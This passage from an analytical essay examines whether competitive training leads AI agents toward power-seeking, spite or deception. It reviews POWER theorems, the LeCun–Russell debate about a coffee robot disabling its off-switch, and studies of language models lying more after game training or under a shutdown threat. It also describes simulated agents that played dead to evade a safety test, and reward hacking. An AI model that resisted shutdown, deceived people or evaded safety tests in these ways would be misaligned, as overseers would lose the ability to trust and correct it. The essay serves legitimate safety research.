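Here s is the agent's current state and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. V\*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards if R were its goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

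Suppose an agent can move to any of several end states and stay there permanently. The table's second column covers goals that give each end state a random reward between 0 and 1. The third covers one fixed goal, which gives a reward of 1 in state A and 0 everywhere else.

| End states within reach | POWER over random goals | POWER with the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 1 |
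| A and B | 0.67 | 1 |
| A and eight others | 0.90 | 1 |

With random goals, each extra option adds value because it might be the best one, but with the fixed goal, all that matters is whether the agent can reach A.

Turner and colleagues argue that most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where left leads to end state A and right leads to a choice between B and C. Each goal assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states in some order. Four of the six possible orders put the 3 on B or C, so going right is best for two thirds of these goals. The general theorem applies to every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. If one action's options include a copy of another's, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

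An agent that is switched off or destroyed has only one end state left, so for most goals, an agent that cares enough about the distant future does better to stay running. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where most reward functions would have the player avoid the ghosts, even though most reward functions are nothing like the game's real score.

A StarCraft agent is trained on one reward function, not a random draw from all the rearrangements, so we can't infer from the theorem whether that function favours holding half the map. Turner and colleagues show that POWER depends heavily on the choice of goals, since the shut-down state has the most POWER if being in it is the only goal in the distribution. They also point out that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions.

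"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that optimal agents which care enough about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But it says there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking POWER, the paper's formal measure of power, disempowers others.

Their proofs cover optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can see in full, whereas StarCraft hides much of the map and AlphaStar's play was not optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later considered a wider range of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random and ones that learn from experience. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind don't establish the convergence on power-seeking that the case for an AI catastrophe needs.

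### POWER when there is an opponent

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, with Turner as his mentor, extended the measure to games with several players. Each player draws a goal at random and then chooses an action. Player i's POWER is

POWER(i, σ) = E_{t_i}[ max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i) ],

where t_i is the player's goal, a_i its action, σ the set of strategies that everyone is using, and σ_−i the other players' part of it. The function f_i gives the reward that player i expects from an action. A player's POWER is therefore the best it could do, averaged over its possible goals, if everybody else carried on as before.

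Stavrianos proves a result for constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add to the same number c. (In a zero-sum game, c is 0.) The players' POWER adds to at least that number:

Σ_i POWER(i, σ) ≥ c,

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best available action earns at least as much as whatever the player is actually doing. What the players actually earn adds to c, so the best they could each earn adds to c or more. The totals match only if every player is already making its best reply, as in a Nash equilibrium.

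In rock-paper-scissors, suppose one player always plays rock and the other chooses at random with equal probability. Nothing the first player does can earn more than an average of 0 against random play, so its POWER is 0. The second player could win every game by switching to paper, so its POWER is 1, even though it is not using the opportunity and averages 0. The table adds two other cases:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's POWER | Player 2's POWER | Sum |
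|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess. Only one can win, but each plays badly enough for the other to have a winning strategy, so both have the power to win.

If player 1 in the first row switches from rock to playing at random, player 2's POWER falls from 1 to 0. Player 1's POWER stays at 0, because it depends only on what player 2 does. By this measure, player 1 has taken away its rival's power without gaining any, merely by correcting its own mistake.

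In a game that consists of a single choice, an agent can raise its own POWER only by getting its rival to play worse, not by playing better itself. M-FOS, the opponent-shaping method, did something like this in matching pennies when it led its opponent from one predictable policy to another. A raid in StarCraft is harder to classify because it changes what both players can do for the rest of the match. The definition of POWER does not cover a sequence of moves, but Stavrianos planned a further extension that would.

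### With one goal, POWER is the value of the best reply

Rock-paper-scissors players have one goal, so there is nothing to average over. The definition then reduces to

POWER(i, σ) = max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, σ_−i),

the reward for a best response. In an even zero-sum contest, this is the same number as the opponent's exploitability. The adversary that won 72 per cent of its games against KataGo showed that the program's exploitability was at least 0.44, so anyone who sits down to play that version of KataGo has POWER of at least 0.44. That includes an amateur who has never heard of the ring attack and will lose every game. The figure describes a hole in KataGo's play and says nothing about what its opponent wants or is able to find.

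The theorem allows many goals, but only if the payoffs add to c for every combination of goals. An agent that wanted both to win the match and to take over its opponent's computer would not meet that condition, because the game's score would not include the opponent's loss of the computer. Power was worth measuring because it is useful for a wide range of goals, but the single-goal version of the theorem leaves out that range and the constant-sum version limits it to goals that exactly oppose the other players'.

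Soon after the result appeared, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, made the related complaint that the theorem only cleanly formalized something obvious: when one player in a zero-sum game plays better, the others are less able to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him, because he had expected the players' POWER to sum to a constant however they played, which the rock-paper-scissors table disproves. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as his single-agent results.

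Turner had earlier considered defining power as what a player can guarantee against everyone else's best efforts. In rock-paper-scissors this would give both players 0 in every row, because anyone can guarantee an average of 0 by playing at random and nobody can guarantee more. The measure would not reflect the advantage a player gains when its rival always chooses rock. Shimi liked the later definition somewhat more once he saw why the sum can exceed the constant. Another commenter still disliked that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, even though this leaves nobody better off.

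Shimi's complaint is fair on the question of what a raid shows, because with a single fixed goal, the theorem adds little to the fact that one player's loss is the other's gain.

A later copy of Stavrianos's post opens with a warning from Turner against treating reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. Reward changes the network during training, but what the network ends up pursuing is a separate question. This weakens the zero-sum argument if it is used to infer that an agent rewarded for winning cares only about winning. Hindering an opponent doesn't show whether the agent has that goal.

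### Does a drive for control have to evolve?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that humans have both because dominance helped our ancestors reproduce, and intelligence helped them become dominant. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They gave the example of elephants, whose males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate, while females live in close groups without clear hierarchies. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

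The premise that AI does not evolve is harder to defend when AI is trained in competition. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* broadly agrees with Zador and LeCun, but reports the opposing view of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who holds that competition among companies and militaries already acts as natural selection on AI. Human Progress itself makes an exception for systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments, and thinks people should avoid creating them.

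AlphaStar's league was not such an environment, since it never replaced a weak main agent with a copy of a strong one. The Quake III population came closer. Its population-based training doubled the relative weight of an internal reward for tagging opponents. That is about as close to an evolved drive as these experiments get, though the designers had initially put the reward there.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued that a drive can arise without evolution or a programmer's intention. Omohundro (2008) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. He writes that unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could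 use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will form the subgoal of getting more of each.

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so taking the opponent's queen is part of winning and not a bid for power. Omohundro's worries about a chess-playing robot all concern what it would do outside the game. AlphaStar could only issue commands to units in StarCraft, so its matches could neither confirm nor refute his prediction.

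The AI researcher Stuart Russell challenged Zador and LeCun's article in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

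Zador answered that a real robot would face a considerable risk of retaliation. LeCun answered that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards. He added that the robot's wish to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives.

A little algebra helps to show where they differ. Let q be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and let k be what pressing the button costs, counted in the same units. The robot gets 1 − q if it leaves the button alone and 1 − k if it presses, so it presses whenever

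q > k.

Russell's toy problem sets k, what the robot loses by pressing the button, at zero. Retaliation would raise k, and so would a penalty that the designers write into the objective. The motive to press is as strong as the risk it removes, q, which is the chance of being switched off before delivering the coffee. That motive may be weak, as LeCun said, but it is enough if k is smaller than q. If q is 1 per cent and k is 0.1 per cent, the robot presses the button. Once it has delivered the coffee, q is zero and the motive disappears, as LeCun also said.

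Turner complained in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the exchange had identified the real question, which is how likely power-seeking is to be the best policy, or to result from training, given a particular environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective. Russell had shown that the probability is not zero. Zador thought killing people would be optimal only under vanishingly rare conditions, but he had no way to measure how rare.

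### Control as a means

One can accept the zero-sum argument and still think the raids matter. They are poor evidence that an agent wants power for its own sake or for use outside the game, but much better evidence against the idea that an agent will control things only if evolution or a programmer gave it a drive to do so.

The hide-and-seek agents that locked away ramps and the Gathering agents that shot their rivals had no direct reward for doing so. Suppose an observer is 50 per cent confident that control requires a built-in drive, and thinks agents would lock ramps with a probability of 5 per cent if that claim is true and 50 per cent if it is false. Seeing locked ramps then gives a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 against the claim and lowers the observer's confidence to 9 per cent. The same kind of behaviour moved the earlier estimate by only half a percentage point, but it has a much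 larger effect here because the hypothesis is different.

Zador and LeCun could reply that they were talking about a drive, and that these agents learned a tactic. The evidence from Gathering partly supports them, because the agents' hostility depended on how useful it was. LeCun also allowed for something like this in the 2019 exchange, when he said that there were plenty of good designs for autonomous machines that find new strategies for an objective in games and simple simulations, but none for the real world.

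However, neither result fully supports Omohundro's prediction. The hiders controlled objects that mattered in the current game, and neither experiment gave the agents any wider use for what they controlled. An agent trained on many different goals, which must act before it knows which goal it will have, would have a reason to collect options in general. At the fork described earlier, if the reward turns out to be in one of the three end states, an agent that goes right can collect it in two of the three cases, while an agent that goes left can collect it in only one. A league that trains agents to win one game gives them much less reason to learn to collect options.

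### Are AlphaStar's feints deception?

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) present AlphaStar as a case of learned deception. StarCraft players see only part of the map, and AlphaStar learned to distract opponents by sending forces to an area it was not going to attack. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. Their definition deliberately does not require the AI system to have beliefs or goals. They ask instead whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it.

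By that definition, a feint is deception, and so is a bluff at poker, which Park and colleagues also list. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also classes AlphaStar's feints as deception. But the zero-sum argument applies to deception too. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets 100 chips to win a pot of 100. The player gains 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so the bluff makes money on average if the opponent folds more than half the time. An agent rewarded only for winning chips can therefore learn to bluff without any preference for deceit. Likewise, an agent rewarded only for winning the game can learn to use a feint to draw the opponent's army to the wrong side of the map.

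The agent may not represent the opponent's beliefs. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes agents that learn ruses by trial and error from agents that model how others draw conclusions and target that process. It places most work on AI deception in the trial-and-error group, including the ruses that the Go program AlphaGo learned by self-play, and adds that such systems are sometimes easy to trick. If AlphaStar learned its feints the same way, training strengthened them because they preceded wins. One could test this by varying what the opponent's scouts had seen. An agent that reasoned about beliefs should stop feinting when the opponent could not see the feint.

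Park and colleagues' example from the board game Diplomacy is more informative. Meta built a program called CICERO to play this game of alliances and conquest, and tried to make it largely honest, partly by training it on a selection of truthful messages. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. This false promise is more surprising than AlphaStar's feints, which nobody had tried to prevent and which anyone would expect of a good player. The example suggests that efforts to make a game-playing system honest can fail, which is a serious finding, but CICERO's aim in deceiving England may have been limited to the game.

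### Which observations would tell the difference?

A useful observation is one that an agent which only wants to win would seldom produce. Four kinds seem promising, though each has an innocent explanation that an experimenter would have to rule out:

| Observation | What an agent that only wants to win would do | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hindering a rival at a cost to its own reward | Avoid it, once well trained | Spite; punishment that teaches the rival; poor training |
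| Keeping control after its goal changes | Give up whatever the new goal doesn't need | Habit |
| Interfering outside the game | Do it only if it helped to win | A loophole that was the easiest route to a win |
| Acting on the training process | Ignore the process, unless that affected its wins | Selection without foresight |

**Hindering at a cost.** This test requires a game that is not zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game harming the opponent never has a net cost. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, supply a suitable measure and a suitable game. They define one agent's power over another as how far it could cut the other's expected return by changing its action for a single step:

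power of j over i = (i's expected return as things stand) − (i's expected return if j takes the action that is worst for i).

The measure distinguishes power from harm. If every action available to agent j would make agent i lose 10 points, j has no power over i, because the loss is inevitable.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random has a power of 1 over an opponent who always chooses rock, because switching to paper would lower the opponent's average payoff from 0 to −1. The switch would also raise the player's own average payoff from 0 to 1, so a player who only wanted to win would make it too.

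In Li and Dennis's Attack-Defense game, which is not zero-sum, each player gets 3 if both choose X. If one of them switches to Z, both get 0. A player can protect itself by choosing Y, which guarantees 2. Two players who choose X therefore have power of 3 over each other, but using it would lower the attacker's own score by 3 too. If an agent trained on its own score still chose Z, the desire for a high score could not explain its choice.

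Even so, choosing Z looks more like spite than power-seeking, since the attacker gains nothing it could use later. An agent that gave up reward to gain lasting control would be better evidence. Suppose a StarCraft agent that is certain to win spends another ten minutes occupying empty territory. In AlphaStar's league, the delay would not have reduced its reward. If the designers subtracted 0.01 from the reward for each extra minute, the agent would lose 0.1 by taking land it didn't need. They would then have to train it for longer to see whether the habit was only an inefficiency that more training would remove.

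LeCun's remark about the coffee robot implies that an agent should drop a subgoal once it no longer has the goal that the subgoal served. An experimenter could test this by training an agent to win by holding territory, then giving it a new task for which territory is useless and checking whether it still fights for territory.

A frozen network would be a poor test subject, because it might keep doing what it learned in training without regard to any objective, as LeCun said of the AI systems of 2019. The agent would have to be able to recognise or learn the new task. If it played the new task well in every other respect but still gave up reward to keep the territory, habit would be a less convincing explanation. The evidence of power-seeking would be stronger still if the agent acquired a new kind of control that had never won it a match.

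Omohundro's chess robot could interfere outside the game by seizing other computers or disabling its opponent's. An agent can do this only if it has access to something besides the game. Most league experiments give it no such access, so the absence of this behaviour in StarCraft or Quake is not reassuring.

If an agent with access did crash its opponent's program, it might still want only to win, but it would have used something outside the game as a means to that goal, as Omohundro predicted. Keeping a foothold on the machine afterward would be stronger evidence of power-seeking, because it would help with many later tasks and not just end one match. The behavior of the OpenAI agents that worked together to learn how METR's evaluation subjects were scored is closer to this sort of evidence than anything in AlphaStar's league.

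An agent might act on the training process itself, by losing on purpose to keep a rival from learning or by protecting its own network from replacement. Selection can produce such behaviour without any planning, even though it looks planned, as population-based training did when it favoured agents that influenced their own future rewards. Park and colleagues describe a case from simulated evolution in which researchers used a safety test to eliminate variants that replicated too fast. Variants that happened to lie still during the test escaped detection and stayed in the population, so the surviving agents had learned to play dead.

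To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to train an agent without selection. Suppose an agent has trained in a league that never replaces anyone, and then learns from a new source, such as a written notice, that the loser of the next match will be deleted. Its past training could not have favoured any particular response to this news. If the agent gave up points to avoid deletion in a match that rewarded only points, neither the game's payoffs nor the league's selection rule would explain that choice.

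## Does training to beat rivals carry over to other settings?

An agent rewarded for defeating others might come to value their defeat, and then act on that value in settings where nobody is an opponent. For example, a language model trained on competitive games and later used to negotiate for a customer might turn down a good deal because the other side would also gain from it.

Results in zero-sum matches cannot show whether this has happened. Suppose an agent values its own payoff, u_i, and also puts a weight w on the other player's payoff, u_j:

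U = u_i + w u_j.

In a zero-sum match u_j = −u_i, so

U = (1 − w) u_i.

An agent with any weight below 1 wants to win, so agents with very different weights would play the match in the same way. A negative weight is a spiteful preference and a positive one is goodwill. The weights matter once the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose the agent can accept a deal that gives each side 3 points, or refuse it and get 2 points while the other side gets nothing:

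| Weight on the other's payoff | Value of winning a match | Value of the deal | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | Accept |

The agent refuses if its weight is below −1/3. But the match gives all three agents the same reward, so it does not favour spite over goodwill. If zero-sum training makes spite more likely, the cause must be something else, such as which goals a network learns most easily or what it had already learned.

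### Four routes to a spiteful preference

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, describe four ways training might produce a spiteful preference. They count vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups as spite, as well as a general wish to harm. They focus on preferences because agents tend to protect their existing ones, so a spiteful preference could outlast the training that caused it. It could also make conflict more likely, since a spiteful agent has less reason to avoid a destructive fight if the other side suffers too.

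The route closest to league training is spite as a direct proxy for reward. If training keeps whichever agent has the highest fitness, agent 1 survives with probability

P(f_1 = max_i f_i),

where f_i is agent i's fitness. Lowering a rival's fitness raises this probability. Suppose agent 1 scores 6, and each of two rivals is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10. Agent 1 comes first with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it can take 2 points from one rival, that rival scores below 6 with a probability of 0.8, and agent 1's chance of coming first rises to 0.48. To gain as much by playing better, it would have to raise its own score to about 6.9.

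So far this shows only that harming rivals helps an agent get selected. Training might also leave the agent wanting to harm rivals for its own sake. An agent that wants to be selected has to work out in each new situation whether hurting a rival would help. An agent that wants its rivals to do badly can skip that step, and it will score about as well if harm nearly always helps in training. Where harm often doesn't help, skipping that step lowers the agent's score. In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, agents trained with plentiful apples did not learn to attack.

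Spite could also work as a commitment device. In Chicken, a driver who would enjoy a crash will not swerve, and a rival who knows this will. The spiteful driver then benefits without a crash. This requires rivals to detect the preference, and Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them.

A system might also learn to value retaliation if it is trained to copy people, or to infer what they want, because people sometimes retaliate when they have nothing to gain by it.

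Finally, a useful tendency might generalise badly. Suppose a group of agents cooperates because they would retaliate permanently against any cheat. If nobody cheats, the agents never retaliate, so training cannot correct a punishment that is far too harsh.

### From competition to a final goal

Macé and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet predict which goals a finished system will have. If early motivations become lasting goals, a developer who wants to prevent spite must predict which motivations training will produce and how they will combine. If early motivations don't matter, the outcome depends on the training objective and the kinds of solutions networks tend to learn. A contest that keeps only the top scorer could then produce spite even in an agent that had adopted the training objective as intended.

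*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, makes a similar argument from evolution. It says that evolution plausibly selected for vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders in humans. It warns that machine learning could favour the same traits if it selects agents on relative performance or gives them opposed objectives.

These are arguments rather than findings, and Macé and colleagues present no experiment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists questions that remain largely unanswered, including whether agents rewarded on relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded on absolute performance.

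In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent. All three models went through the same kind of selection, so the selection rule alone did not determine the outcome.

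### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. One method taught the model to imitate the winning messages, and a second, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience members thought.

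El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new items per task for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
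| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. The largest increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which went from about 17 posts to 49. Other changes are small enough to be chance. For example, the 40 per cent relative increase in Qwen's misrepresentation was a change from about 9 pitches to 13.

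The models also became more persuasive. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The harmful effects were less consistent when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6 per cent.

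This is good evidence that training a model to win over an audience can make it less honest, but it is little evidence about hostility to rivals, because neither message could affect the other and the false claims misled the audience. El and Zou also didn't compare their models with one trained on ratings of single messages. An audience that likes an invented product feature would probably reward it even without a second pitch to compare it with. They checked only the kinds of message the models had trained on, so their results don't show whether the dishonesty would spread to other work.

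### What carries over from zero-sum games?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SPIRAL* that reasoning skills can carry over from competitive games to other settings. They trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. One network played both sides, and all three games were zero-sum, with a final reward of +1, 0 or −1.

They then tested the models on eight sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training the same model to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games raised its score to 39.7 per cent. Models with more prior training gained less. One that had already learned to reason through problems improved only from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent.

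Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning patterns that might explain the gain. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72 per cent of game records and 71 per cent of maths solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of game records but only 28 per cent of maths solutions, where such calculations are less often useful.

The main experiments did not measure whether the models became more aggressive, less honest or less cooperative. They did include Truth and Deception, a game not used in training. Against a fixed opponent, the model trained on all three games won 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for the untrained model. A standard version of the model, trained to follow instructions but not to play games, won 76 per cent, so the difference may come largely from understanding the task. Playing a deception game well also does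 not show a preference for deceiving people.

### Lying before and after training

He, Li and colleagues (2026) test honesty more directly in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which a few players hide their identities from the majority. In Werewolves, for example, the villagers try to vote out the werewolves among them. The model first imitated winning play by stronger models, then trained with GRPO on a reward that depended on whether its team won.

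Its win rate on the three games rose from 33 per cent to 81 per cent after 180 updates. He and colleagues also used another language model to label what the hidden players said, in these games and three new ones. The table shows the percentage of their speeches that contained each kind of deception:

| Hidden players' speeches | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
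|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse a player known to be innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| State a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Tell a white lie | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The model came to favour accusations that other players could not disprove over false statements that they could check. Outside the games, He and colleagues tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. The model lied outright in 62 per cent of them before training, 47 per cent after imitation and 31 per cent after 240 updates. Between the last two tests, partial lies, such as evasion and concealment, rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and the rate of truthful answers did not change significantly.

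So a way of deceiving that the reward favoured in games also became more common in conversations without an opposing team. A style of speech carried over rather than a wish to defeat anyone, since a spiteful preference would not explain why the model told fewer outright lies. Competition may not be the cause, because He and colleagues did not train a comparison model for as long on tasks without rivals.

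The same training taught cooperation within the majority team. Players who could inspect others' identities more often shared what they had found, and villagers were more likely to vote together. The hidden players' success carried over less well. Their success rate rose from 52 to 74 per cent against the model they had trained against, but stayed at 37.5 per cent against a new one.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models bidding for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had private information about what it could deliver. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' public claims. After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

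Before any revision, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, even without permission to deceive. After revision, the share of turns containing deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in every model. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

Ying and colleagues also tested instructions from one scenario in nine new ones. Two models told to refine their deception won every new contract, while Qwen won only 67 per cent when told to improve by honest means. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better than honesty, but two of the models using the supposedly honest strategies made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for models that had revised their instructions freely.

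The new scenarios were still contests, and the models' networks never changed. Deleting the revised instructions would presumably remove the new behaviour, so this result is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the experiment by He and colleagues.

Telling a model that it can lose seems to cause little deception by itself. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models deceived in at most 1.3 per cent of cases when told what counted as losing a game. A threat of shutdown raised the rate to 27 per cent in Gemini-2.5-Flash and 42 per cent in Qwen-3-235B, while GPT-4o never deceived. The rules quoted for the Vending-Bench Arena combine competition with a shutdown threat, so the threat may explain more of the deception there than the rivalry does.

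### Are game-trained policies too narrow to carry goals elsewhere?

One view is that competitive training produces only moves for one game, not a general goal that could cause harm in another setting. AlphaStar could only command units in StarCraft, so even if it had learned to value its opponents' defeat, it could not have acted on this elsewhere. The adversary that beat KataGo could not play ordinary Go well.

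This argument is convincing for StarCraft and Go programs but much less so for language models, because the same network can play a game, write an advertisement and answer a customer. The *SPIRAL* results show that training on games can change how such a network does other work.

Even in language models, much of what competitive training teaches remains narrow. The models trained by He and colleagues improved their average rating across 17 games, but mainly through gains in games with hidden roles and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining games. Their ratings in bluffing games did not change significantly. Training the main model for another 60 updates raised its win rate on the training games from 81 to 86 per cent but lowered it on the three new games from 54 to 45 per cent. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) likewise finds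 that rewarding only wins and losses does not reliably produce a general ability to work out hidden roles.

A model can also become a good competitor without becoming uncooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models and finds that they play competitive games similarly but differ up to 48-fold in cooperation. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size or reasoning ability did. The comparison did not involve training on games, but it suggests that skill at competing does little to determine how willing a model is to cooperate.

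Some evidence, however, suggests that bad behaviour learned in a narrow task can spread. El and Zou describe work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow, unsafe data became harmful or deceptive in other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models became dishonest when as little as 1 per cent of their training examples were misaligned.

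Anthropic reported a related effect in 2025. A model that learned to get high scores by cheating instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking, also misbehaved in other ways. As in competitive training, the reward favoured a particular behaviour, and any wider effects were unintended.

Reward hacking is an imperfect analogy for training to beat rivals. It needs no rival, and a model can recognise it as cheating, whereas the aim of a game is to beat an opponent within the rules. That difference may matter, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work on "inoculation prompting", in which telling a model to misbehave during training improves its behaviour afterwards. The rules of Werewolves, which allow players to lie, might have a similar effect by marking the lies as part of the game. But *Conditional misalignment* also warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until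 something in the context triggers it. A model might therefore behave well in ordinary tests but badly in a real negotiation that resembles a game.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a language model on the same general-sum game, rewarding one for its own points and the other for its lead over its opponent. Both copies would then face a noncompetitive task in which they could give up some of their own payoff to reduce a stranger's. If the copy rewarded for its lead did so more often than the other, that would be evidence of a spiteful preference.

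A third copy, trained for as long on tasks without rivals, would show how much of any change came from training in general. *Coopshift* (2026) shows why this comparison is needed. It tested seven model families at different stages of ordinary, non-competitive training. Showing the models 40 rounds of a game's history instead of two reduced cooperation by an average of about 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after alignment training.

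### Can developers remove the pressure towards spite?

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their absolute performance when candidates interact in training. This removes the reward for harm whose only benefit is to lower a rival's rank. Oesterheld's two-group tournament has the same purpose when agents must be ranked. But selecting on absolute performance makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum match, where absolute and relative performance are equivalent.

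Absolute scores can also encourage collusion. In the earlier example of two sellers competing for 100 customers, each seller earns $32.50 if they avoid undercutting each other, but almost nothing if both charge barely more than cost. Sellers scored on profit therefore have a reason to collude. Scoring them on their lead over each other removes that reason, because the lead is zero either way, and this leaves customers better off.

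Another proposal is to reward agents partly for others' success. With a weight λ on the other player's payoff, the reward becomes

r_i = u_i + λu_j.

If an action gains the agent 1 point and costs the other player 3, a weight of 0.5 on the other player's payoff changes the agent's reward from +1 to −0.5, so the agent learns to avoid the action. But in a zero-sum match, the reward becomes (1 − λ)u_i. With λ at 0.5, a win earns +0.5 and a loss −0.5, so the agent has the same reason to win. If the training method divides rewards by their spread, as GRPO usually does, the change in reward size disappears too.

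Concern for a rival can also hurt people outside the game. If each seller cared about the other's profit as much as its own, it would value the truce at $65 and undercutting at $64, so it would keep the truce and customers would go on paying the higher price.

Developers could also use fewer zero-sum tasks, but they may lose some performance gains. In *SPIRAL*, self-play on zero-sum games raised one model's average score by 10.5 percentage points, though the paper did not test whether cooperative games would have worked as well. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities, but make an exception for Debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Games that are not zero-sum are not always safer, since some, such as Chicken, can reward an agent for being known to be spiteful.

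Adding other tasks may do more than removing zero-sum ones. An agent trained only on matches gets the same reward whether it is spiteful or generous. If it also trains on deals like the one at the start, a spiteful agent earns 2 points instead of 3, so training can correct the spite. The agent might still learn to be spiteful only in situations that look like matches. Macé and colleagues therefore also propose searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful behaviour there.

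A penalty on all harm would go too far, because agents sometimes have to punish cheating to discourage it. Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good tests to tell such punishment from spite. Rivals might also offer worse deals to an AI system they believed was less spiteful, but Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, partly because other agents may not know how the system was trained.

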